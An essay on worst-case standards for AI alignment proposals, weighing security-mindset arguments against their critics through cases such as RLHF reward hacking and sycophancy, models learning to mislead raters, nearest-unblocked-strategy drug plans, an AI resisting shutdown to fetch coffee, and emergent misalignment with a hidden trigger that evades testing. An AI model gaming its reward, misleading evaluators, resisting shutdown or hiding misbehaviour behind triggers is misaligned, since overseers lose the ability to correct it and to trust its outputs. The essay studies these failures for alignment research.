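# Worst-case standards for judging AI alignment proposals, and their critics

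## What the worst-case standard asks of a proposal

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. An alignment proposal is a method of training, checking or restraining a system to achieve this, with some reason to think it will work. Researchers disagree about how strictly to judge proposals before anyone relies on them. Some apply a worst-case standard, which means they reject a proposal if they can find any plausible way for it to fail, however unlikely. Critics think this standard leads researchers to reject workable proposals because of dangers that nobody has good reason to expect.

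One proposal that fails the standard is to train a model on human ratings of its answers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies have used variants of it in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about its weaknesses. Raters reward answers that look good to them, so a capable enough model will learn to produce answers that only look good. Under the worst-case standard, this objection is enough to reject the proposal and look for a better one.

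### How training on human ratings works

The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can define one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip this way. The robot began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one that was closer to a backflip. The software looked for a scoring rule that best explained the person's choices, and the robot practised to score highly under that rule while the person went on comparing clips. The training took about 900 bits of feedback and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

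The model in training is the policy, a rule for choosing outputs or actions. For a language model, the policy gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The learned scoring rule is the reward model, used in place of human judges because they cannot rate millions of outputs. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In older reinforcement learning, the environment supplied the score, as a video game does. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, replaced that score with a human overseer who only has to say which of two stretches of behaviour is better.

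In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the version that has become standard for language models. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text, train it to imitate good answers written by people, and then collect comparisons between pairs of its answers. They fit the reward model on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores. The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and 88 per cent when it leads by two.

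Liu and colleagues give an example of how little a comparison conveys. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone. The reward model has to infer from many such choices which of these qualities people were rewarding.

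Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better at the task. The standard method therefore already includes a precaution against the objector's worry, though the penalty limits how far the policy can move without correcting the scores.

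### From a fooled camera to a rejected proposal

This worry dates back to the beginning of the method. In another of OpenAI's 2017 tasks, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it on video. It learned to hold its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp on video. Training made this behavior more frequent because it won approval, even though nobody had given the robot a motive to deceive.

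Objectors extend the case to systems that understand a task better than their raters do. Some of the plans such a system could propose will be harmful but look excellent to a person who cannot follow the details. A weak system may never find those plans. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the objective, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. If that is right, good behaviour from today's model is weak evidence that a stronger successor trained the same way will also behave well.

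*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can amplify one fault, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. If raters favour agreeable answers, the reward model can learn this bias, and optimization then enlarges it. In the paper's idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose that half of a model's answers to a mistaken user endorse the mistake, and that endorsing it always scores one point higher than correcting it. The share of endorsing answers rises from 50 to 73 per cent at β = 1, and to 95 per cent at β = 3. A model that never endorsed the mistake before training would still never endorse it, because this process only reweights answers that the model could already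 give. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common.

It is harder to say how often ordinary training makes models better at misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long stories or solved programming problems. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but not correct more often. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the story questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

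Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward model had never seen the stories, and that the policy had seen versions so shortened that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They re-ran only one of the settings, without the human judges. The newer model also did not game its reward even when they put the shortened stories back, which makes their diagnosis less certain. Still, the original figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is in normal training. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates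 an incentive to mislead.

Under the worst-case standard, this uncertainty about frequency does not save the proposal. An objector has to describe a way it could fail that fits everything known about the world, but does not have to show that the failure is common or has ever happened. Christiano, who helped invent the method, has rejected it on these grounds, though he said he did not know whether or when the failure would occur. Rejecting the method in this sense means that it is not yet an answer to the alignment problem, but people can still use it on present systems.

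### Optimizers and adversaries

These examples involve optimizers, but nothing in them was trying to cause harm. An optimizer is any process that searches among options for those that score high on some metric, whether or not it has intentions. An adversary is an optimizer that searches for ways to make a safety measure fail, and adapts when the measure changes. In the robot hand example, OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Once the trick stopped winning approval, a search for approval no longer favored it. An adversary set on avoiding a real grasp would have started looking for a way around the lines.

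An optimizer can do a lot of damage without aiming to. Even when the errors in a set of estimates are purely random, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* after noticing that he had been mixing up the two situations himself. In one, ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably find something they miss. Only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, but that is no comfort because the AI is selecting for those actions. Blocking some of its routes to disaster while leaving others open achieves very little.

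The other situation is training itself, where the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters is not adversarial. If half of the policies it might arrive at were safe, it would have about a 50% chance of producing a safe one. Shlegeris writes that with dangerous policies of this sort, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

Training on human ratings falls somewhere between his two cases. Training does not select for failure itself, so it does not favor a flaw that earns no extra reward. But it does favor a flaw that raises the score, and does so more strongly as optimization increases. Counting the bad policies would therefore understate the danger if many of them score well, while treating training as an adversary would overstate it if few of them do.

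### Five standards

In a public exchange with Christiano about how he does research, another researcher set out five standards that people might hold an alignment proposal to, from the most lenient to the most severe:

1. Naive alignment: the designers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how the proposal works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure does not look like the most likely outcome.
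3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and cannot think of any plausible way for it to fail.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they cannot think of any way for it to fail that is even logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they can also write out an argument that it will not fail, from fairly concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The last name comes from computer security, where a security mindset is the habit of distrusting one's own assumptions and asking how someone could make a system fail. The researcher who drew up the list expected that many AI companies would stop at naive alignment in practice, and that the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, would reach the typical case.

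Training on human ratings passes the naive test, since the backflip is such a story. Whether it passes the typical-case test is an empirical question, so the dispute over the story questions is relevant. A defender can cite the corrected run, in which the model's accuracy and reward rose together, while an opponent can cite sycophancy. Neither piece of evidence changes the result of the worst-case test, which the proposal fails if the story about good-looking answers is plausible.

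The standard then depends heavily on the meaning of "plausible". As the same researcher remarked, a loose reading turns the worst-case standard into ordinary paranoia, and a strict reading brings it close to the typical case. Christiano replied that he does not see worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different. He placed them on a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line between them, because the most plausible remaining failure can become less plausible as the work goes on, until it is obviously not worth worrying about. He took the security mindset to be a later stopping point for the same kind of work, and expected experiments to increasingly replace theory along the way. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it is less helpful to somebody who has to decide today whether a proposal passes, since two people can apply the standard in good faith and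 disagree.

### The two halves of the dispute

Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing the question of when people should believe that things will go badly from the question of when they should concentrate on the cases where things go badly, regardless of how likely those cases are.

Half of the dispute, then, is about whether anything searches for the loopholes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long urged alignment researchers to adopt the security mindset, worries that a system trained to predict human preferences would look for ways to make those preferences easier to predict. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, replies that such a system would make predictions without having prediction as a goal, much as people see without organising their lives around seeing well. If Pope is right, a loophole may exist for years without anything exploiting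 it.

The other half is whether designers should assume a search even if there is none. Shlegeris compares this assumption to that of cryptographers, who design as if an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that most messages have no eavesdropper, but a solution to the hard case also covers the easier ones. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives another reason for caution, which is that even an AI that isn't pretending to be aligned needs motivations that carry over safely to unfamiliar situations the first time safety depends on it. A critic can accept both points and still object that a designer who plans for an adversary that never appears may reject a proposal that would have worked.

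## The argument from computer security

Defenders of the worst-case standard often appeal to how security professionals think. In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained a card that the buyer filled in with an address, and the company would mail the ants there. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier was more struck that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote down.

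In his account, good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. A student on a university security course collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered whether a thief could do the same. She also considered whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax, which is a separate question because a weakness may not be worth fixing.

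Several readers objected that good engineers study failure too. One reader replied that engineers mostly prepare for floods, lightning and excess loads, whereas security professionals prepare for someone deliberately gaming the system. Yudkowsky argues that deliberate attack is only one case of a more general problem. If preparing for attackers were the whole difference, the security mindset would have little to offer the designers of an AI that doesn't want to harm anyone.

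### Removing assumptions

He made the argument in 2017, in two fictional dialogues between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, they discuss how to protect a file of passwords. Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key elsewhere on the machine. Coral calls this ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. But if the machine can decrypt the passwords, an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys in seven places would not be much safer than hiding two, because an attacker who has reached two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

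Coral would store no passwords at all. The machine keeps only a hash of each one, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. When somebody logs in, the machine hashes what they typed and compares the results. A thief who reads the file still has nothing to type in. The design no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file, and for Coral, removing such assumptions is the deeper half of the security mindset. (Her "ordinary paranoia" is less demanding than the standard of that name in the list of five.)

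Other assumptions remain, and Coral suggests writing them down as plain facts that are easier to check than "Nobody can guess a password." One is that every password is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 possibilities, and another is that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. If both are true, an attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a given password. Coral derives the limit on tries from smaller claims that a designer can check separately: the system accepts one attempt per second on each connection, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker never opens as many as 300,000 connections at once. These limits allow at most about 800 billion attempts.

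An unwritten assumption can still undo the design. *AI safety mindset*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of a builder who proves mathematically that a program answers every wrong password with "Nope" and nothing else, then locks the machine in a fortress. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker can use the delay to work out the characters one after another. For a password of 20 lowercase letters, this takes at most 520 different guesses, each repeated many times to average out network delays, even though there are about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords.

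Security professionals presume that a new scheme is flawed. Unlike a bridge, which just has to stand up, a cryptographic scheme has to withstand every attack an opponent can think of, and surviving all the attacks so far is only partial evidence that it will.

### Selection without an enemy

Amber concludes that security is hard because programmers face an intelligent enemy. Coral replies: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would take around 10^2291 seconds to find one (the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old), but an attacker who understands the program might still find one.

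An attacker succeeds by choosing inputs that cause trouble. A search for high scores can also favour such inputs, without any malice, if misbehaviour happens to raise the score. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, suggests that security methods may be necessary wherever a complex system has to stay robust under strong optimization, whether the pressure comes from outside or inside the system. A powerful AI would put this kind of pressure on itself when searching for the best plan.

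When nobody intends harm, as in training on human ratings, the analogy to computer security holds only for flaws that raise the score. It therefore supports a thorough search for those flaws but gives much less reason to worry about others.

A commenter on Arbital's article found it easy to defend the assumption that a search for the highest score may succeed very well, but more speculative to assume that ordinary training may produce a malicious superintelligence with aims of its own. The commenter saw no argument for treating the latter as a security problem. Another participant replied that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people ended up with other aims. The participant added that a system with the wrong aims might pretend to have the right ones, and checking it would then take the same care as checking software against clever attackers. This is a reason to apply security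 methods to such a system, but it does not establish how likely training is to produce one. Pope and other critics think that no adversary exists unless alignment has already failed.

### The omnipotence test and the non-adversarial principle

Arbital has two design rules that apply this reasoning to AI. One is the omnipotence test, described in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. Designers ask whether an AI would stay safe, or at least fail safely, if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If not, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain such powers. The article compares this to a rocket program that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix it even if no such alignment were due for a century, because a correct program does not blow up the rocket under any conditions.

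The test rules out designs that rely on guesses about an AI's limits. Programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button are assuming that they can react in time. Under a better design, the AI would detect the gain and stop until somebody approved it. Similarly, an AI restricted to methods its operators have approved would not use a newly discovered method until they approved it.

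Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. If an AI has an off switch, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, rather than how to guard it. They may still disconnect the machine from the internet, much as a nuclear plant has a containment shell, but their plan should not depend on that precaution.

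Arbital lists the test, in which designers imagine an AI with unlimited power, as a special case of the principle that they should not plan for a fight with it. The two seem to conflict, but they fit together in the central case, where an AI is searching for a way out of a sealed computer. The AI may have failed so far only because it lacks the ability, and imagining it with unlimited ability reveals the harmful search.

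The test is stricter, though. A policy trained on human ratings could fail it without ever looking for a way to harm anyone, because the highest-scoring of all possible answers might be harmful. Some critics have used the non-adversarial principle itself to argue against designs in which an AI tries to satisfy a grader. According to Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, designers can follow the principle either by giving the AI safe aims in some area or by keeping it from searching there at all. An AI restricted in the second way passes the test only if the restriction would still hold after the AI suddenly gained power.

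A commenter on the test asked whether a failure under extreme conditions always matters. A system might become unsafe if one of its parts became all-knowing while the others did not. But the commenter did not expect large gaps in ability to go unnoticed, and thought designers could state fairly precisely how small the gap had to stay. The reply was that the system should detect the gap and limit the stronger part or shut down. The disagreement is about whether designers may rely on a well-supported estimate. NASA's example does not settle it, because fixing one bug may take far less work than redesigning an AI.

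Nobody yet knows how to carry out the non-adversarial principle in general. An AI told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. If designers make it want to shut down whenever people want it to, it gains a reason to influence what people want.

### Patches and returning attackers

elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, draws on more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. Every year, this pseudonymous professional tested one organization's systems and reported the same weakness, which let an attacker slip code into its web pages. The developers kept writing more complicated filters to catch the latest attack, and a new variation kept getting through. The real repair was to encode text from users so that browsers would not run it as code. Even so, elspood recommends keeping lists of attacks, because the industry needed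 many examples before it understood the repair. Development teams that elspood advised had to imagine at least three ways to abuse each new feature.

Careful design solved only part of the problem. elspood found ways to stop developers from introducing about 80 per cent of web vulnerabilities, often by removing access to risky functions, but doubts that most AI research could work under such restrictions.

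The filters failed because an attacker responded with a new attack. Ordinary training has no such attacker, which is why a simple repair was enough for OpenAI's robot hand. Defenders answer that optimization can defeat a patch without anyone intending it. If designers block one loophole and the next-best way to score highly is a similar loophole, further training will tend to find it. Arbital calls this "nearest unblocked strategy" behaviour. Whether it happens depends on which option scores next best, which can't be determined from a history of website attacks.

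### The demand for a demonstration

Security professionals also have a custom that works against the worst-case standard. They give no credit for a claimed flaw until someone demonstrates a working attack, known as a proof of concept. lc (2023) recommends this custom to alignment researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, where "POC || GTFO" means roughly "proof of concept or get out". People remember warnings that came true and forget those that did not, which rewards warning about everything. Attacks that look convincing on paper also tend to fail on some technical detail, often because an engineer anticipated them.

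lc imagines somebody in the 1980s warning the programmer of fingerd, a network service, that an overlong message might corrupt the program's memory. Arguing in the abstract, they agree on a defence against an attack that would not normally work. In another version, the critic spends eight weeks building a real attack and learns that the flaw is worse than expected and works differently, so they choose a better defence. lc admits that a cleverer attacker still gets past it. The lasting repair would have been to change the programming language or its compiler so that such corruption could not occur, which is Coral's kind of solution.

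Defenders can point to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole, even if no one has exploited it. In Coral's view, a crash proves that the developers' beliefs about the program are false. But a crash is an observed failure, and security professionals have long seen crashes lead to break-ins. Work on quantum-resistant encryption is a better precedent. Cryptographers held a conference on it in 2006, when the largest number anyone had factored with the relevant quantum algorithm was 15. They had no working attack, but they had a mathematical argument that one would work on a large enough quantum computer.

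A later reviewer of lc's post pointed out that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and proposed a softer rule that critics should either demonstrate the flaw or admit they are unsure. This seems about right for a critic who says that a particular failure will happen. A critic applying the worst-case standard needs less evidence, because they claim only that there is not yet enough reason to trust a proposal. A demonstration on a smaller system would still help show whether the failure they describe is plausible.

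### When insecurity is tolerable

Most software is insecure, but people still find it very useful. A commenter on Yudkowsky's second dialogue, who had worked in fraud prevention, described companies that lose a little to fraud every year and decline the elaborate protections that security experts recommend. A hundredfold increase in these losses would ruin them, but they consider that unlikely. elspood mentions TJX, whose share price quickly recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history.

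Yudkowsky accepts much of this. If a product cannot destroy anything important, he thinks its makers should usually fix bugs as they appear. Coral's optimistic estimate is that security adds at least two years or 50 per cent to a novel project's development time, whichever is less. Defenders think advanced AI justifies the extra time because people may not be able to recover from a failure. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains their comparison of advanced AI with space probes, which engineers cannot fully test before the one real landing. Probes have no attackers, so this part of the case rests on the stakes and the lack of a second try. By the same reasoning, a system does not need the strictest standard if people can notice and repair its mistakes.

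In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) himself rejects worst-case thinking as a guide to decisions. He objects that it counts the risks of an action but not the benefits, and that it requires proof that a nightmare is impossible. It can also support either side of a question, since a nuclear plant might melt down, but going without it might cause a disastrous power shortage. An AI developer could likewise argue that rejecting a workable safety method leaves AI development to a more careless competitor, as Amber fears in the dialogue. Defenders can reply that a researcher who rejects a proposal on paper loses little by looking for a better one. They can also cite Schneier's view that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it, although a justification can weigh costs against benefits without ruling out every plausible failure.

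The commenter who questioned the analogy on Arbital also argued that some proposals look troubling to a security professional while others would fail for practical reasons, such as making AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run, and that effort spent on one problem leaves less for the other. The commenter preferred to find workable approaches first and adopt the security mindset as those approaches became clearer, and guessed that the same order would have suited the early days of cryptography.

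## The argument from unknown unknowns

Leaving the security mindset until later makes sense if designers can see the remaining dangers coming. Defenders of the worst-case standard doubt that they can. Their argument does not need an attacker:

1. Any list of the ways a design could fail is incomplete.
2. Some of the failures missing from the list would be catastrophic, and nobody could undo them.
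3. A design with no loophole for even the most capable optimizer to find would be safe against unlisted failures too.
4. Designers of advanced AI should therefore aim for such a design, and should not settle for one that handles every failure they know about.

The missing failures are unknown unknowns. Nobody has thought of them, so nobody can test for them by name.

This conclusion is not quite the worst-case standard, because a proposal could survive a thorough search for plausible failures and still contain one that nobody thought of. The search gives only indirect evidence about such failures. If a critic breaks a proposal in an afternoon, the proposal probably has other flaws, so patching only the one the critic found is a poor response.

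### Options the designer did not consider

One reason to expect gaps in the list is that an AI may consider more options than its designer did. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets this out semi-formally. Let U be the measure that the AI maximizes, and V what the designer really values. The designer goes through a set of options, Π_N, and finds that π₁ has the highest expected U. π₁ also does well on V, so building an AI that maximizes U seems like a good idea. But the AI searches a different set, Π_M, which contains π₁ and an option π₀ that the designer missed, with E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]. If π₀ does badly on V, it is an unforeseen maximum.

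At a 2009 conference, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data over time. He expected this to motivate science and art, since a scientific law, for example, sums up many observations in a short formula. In the discussion afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key and later reveals the key. The stream would look random until the key appeared, and then it would compress to almost nothing. The AI would score far more by repeating this than by doing science.

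Arbital suggests that people overlook options such as encrypting strings of digits because they search for plans they would like. Testing may not reveal the problem either if the system is still too weak to carry out π₀.

If a rule blocks π₀, the AI may choose a similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan and penalize it, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts planning research into a new one. After they rule out forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, it plans a machine to do so, then considers paying humans to do it, and eventually designs an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. The programmers penalize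 that too, and the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

The story holds only if the AI is searching for whatever best meets its criterion, in a setting too complicated for the programmers to describe all the options close to the one they ban. In noughts and crosses, they could ban the centre square and check that no other square is nearly equivalent. The programmers must also lack an exact definition of what they want, unlike chess programmers, who can define a win.

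In a comment on the article, Christiano agreed with most of this, but took it as an argument against particular designs. He thought nobody reasonable would build a system to "maximize X, but rule out some bad solutions" with improvised penalties, because that looks hopeless for many reasons. The article's author replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options, even if they didn't start out that way. Their dispute is about the maximizer picture, which models an advanced AI as an agent that picks the highest-scoring of all possible plans. If Christiano is right, the heroin story has little bearing on the systems people will actually build, though designers could still overlook other kinds of failure.

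### How engineers prepare for failures they cannot list

Engineers have long dealt with failures they did not list in advance, usually without imagining an attacker. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain these principles. In decision theory, people face risk when they know the probabilities of the outcomes, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty when they do not know the probabilities well or do not even know the possible outcomes.

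A safety reserve is extra strength. If engineers give a bridge a safety factor of 2, they calculate that it can carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, reports that such factors are meant to cover heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, human error, faulty theory and "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". Engineers cannot easily turn the last three into probabilities. Hansson remarks that it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

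Redundancy is a second precaution. In the Swedish nuclear waste plan that Hansson describes, the waste goes into a copper canister, which is surrounded by clay and buried deep in rock chosen to limit leaks. A standard risk calculation would not require all three barriers. But if the canister failed for a reason missing from the calculation, the clay and rock might still hold the waste.

Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save, so an economist recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should reject this advice, because the calculation may be wrong and the result could be disastrous. The builders of the *Titanic* believed that its watertight compartments made it unsinkable, and gave it lifeboats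 for only about half the people on board.

These practices support the worry about incomplete lists, but they are usually less strict than a worst-case standard. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 may still collapse under three times the expected load. Engineers accept this because they can roughly estimate the load and because nothing is searching for the weight that would break the bridge.

Strong optimization weakens that reassurance. Suppose three independent checks on an AI's plans each miss one harmful plan in a hundred. All three will miss about one in a million, which is excellent if harmful plans turn up occasionally and at random. But among a billion harmful plans, about a thousand would pass all three checks, and an AI that searches for high-scoring plans that pass might find one of them. Extra barriers still help, but the chance that a harmful plan gets through could be much higher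 than one in a million.

Inherently safe design transfers better because it removes a hazard instead of containing it. For example, an engineer uses fireproof material rather than flammable material that somebody has to keep cool. Storing hashes instead of passwords follows the same principle, as does restricting an AI to methods that people have approved. That restriction would leave designers with fewer failures to foresee, although they could still approve something dangerous by mistake.

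### A failure that few researchers expected

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that hardly anyone had anticipated. They were studying fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on a small, specialized set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw.

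The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100. Curious, they asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. They then tried harmless questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humans, and it told a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding". The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

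The published version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Quanta Magazine reports a lower rate, 5.9 per cent, on a larger set of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often, and the small GPT-4o mini gave them only when the researchers asked for code.

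The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes control experiments that helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned. So did a model trained on the same insecure answers when the requests asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. In another test, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so someone who did not know the trigger could have tested the model and found nothing wrong.

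Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various experimental results. According to Aaronson's *The Evil Vector*, the team included the real result without identifying it, to forestall claims that anyone could have predicted it. The researchers rated it highly surprising. These ratings don't directly measure how many researchers would have foreseen the failure, but people who are astonished by a description of a result are unlikely to have planned a test for it.

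In a later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effect is predictable before training. They compared the original model's internal representations of 822 test prompts with its representations of the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was to the examples, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

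Li and colleagues' measurements predict only which prompts will bring out the misalignment, given that narrow training can cause it. The researchers knew what to look for because others had found the effect by accident about a year and a half earlier. They also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. Both choices can make a correlation look stronger, though they found the pattern across many layers.

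Researchers still disagree about the cause. Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a version of that idea. Blocking a small set of the model's pre-existing internal patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly.

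Emergent misalignment is good evidence that lists of failures are incomplete, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. It caused no catastrophe, and researchers at OpenAI found that further fine-tuning could reverse it. The model also did not exploit a loophole, because nothing in its training rewarded hostile answers to unrelated questions. The failure would still have occurred if designers had made sure that every high-scoring answer on the coding task was harmless except for its security flaws. The claim that a design without loopholes is safe against unlisted failures therefore holds only if "without loopholes" means that the design stays safe whatever the model does. This is much harder to achieve than a sound measure of success.

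### Surprises in both directions

A critic can point out that any list of the ways a proposal could fail is incomplete, including the list for a rival proposal. If the possibility of an unlisted failure were enough to rule out a proposal, it would rule out all of them. It is a reason to prefer one proposal to another only if they differ in how much they leave unknown. Hansson's engineers do compare designs this way, and they prefer a design whose dangers they can bound more tightly, even if they cannot give exact probabilities.

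Surprises can also be welcome. Pope notes that classical learning theory led many experts to expect that very large neural networks would memorize their training examples and do badly on new ones. The networks generalized well, and much of modern AI depends on this. He also recalls that Yudkowsky used generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, as an example of a complicated idea that could not have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said his first attempt worked and took less than a day.

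Even emergent misalignment may be partly good news. If training a model to behave badly in one way makes it behave worse in others, good behavior might spread too. Aaronson reports that Yudkowsky called the finding "possibly" the best alignment news he had heard all year. Yudkowsky and Soares are more reserved in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book. They consider it a minor positive sign that relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than they had expected.

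Yudkowsky does not expect surprises to balance out. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that this was little comfort. People building their first rocket will make mistakes, he argued, but it would be strange if a mistake sent the rocket twice as high on half the fuel.

Pope replied that Yudkowsky had confused two roles. If an engineer who says a rocket will work is wrong about something, the rocket is less likely to work. But Pope sees Yudkowsky as more like an outside commentator who gives specific reasons why the rocket will fail, and if some of those reasons are wrong, it is more likely to work. Pope has doubts about comparing AI to rockets, but otherwise accepts that the remark would make sense if Yudkowsky had meant it for optimists.

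Pope is right about the logic. Suppose a critic gives a proposal a 5 per cent chance of success if the critic's objections are sound, and a 50 per cent chance if they are not. A critic who is 90 per cent confident in the objections should put the overall chance at 9.5 per cent. If that confidence falls to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 23 per cent. But the rise depends on the chance of success assumed if the objections are unsound. Someone who thinks that a first attempt at any complicated machine nearly always fails might put that at 5 per cent too, and losing confidence in particular objections would then leave the overall chance at 5 per cent.

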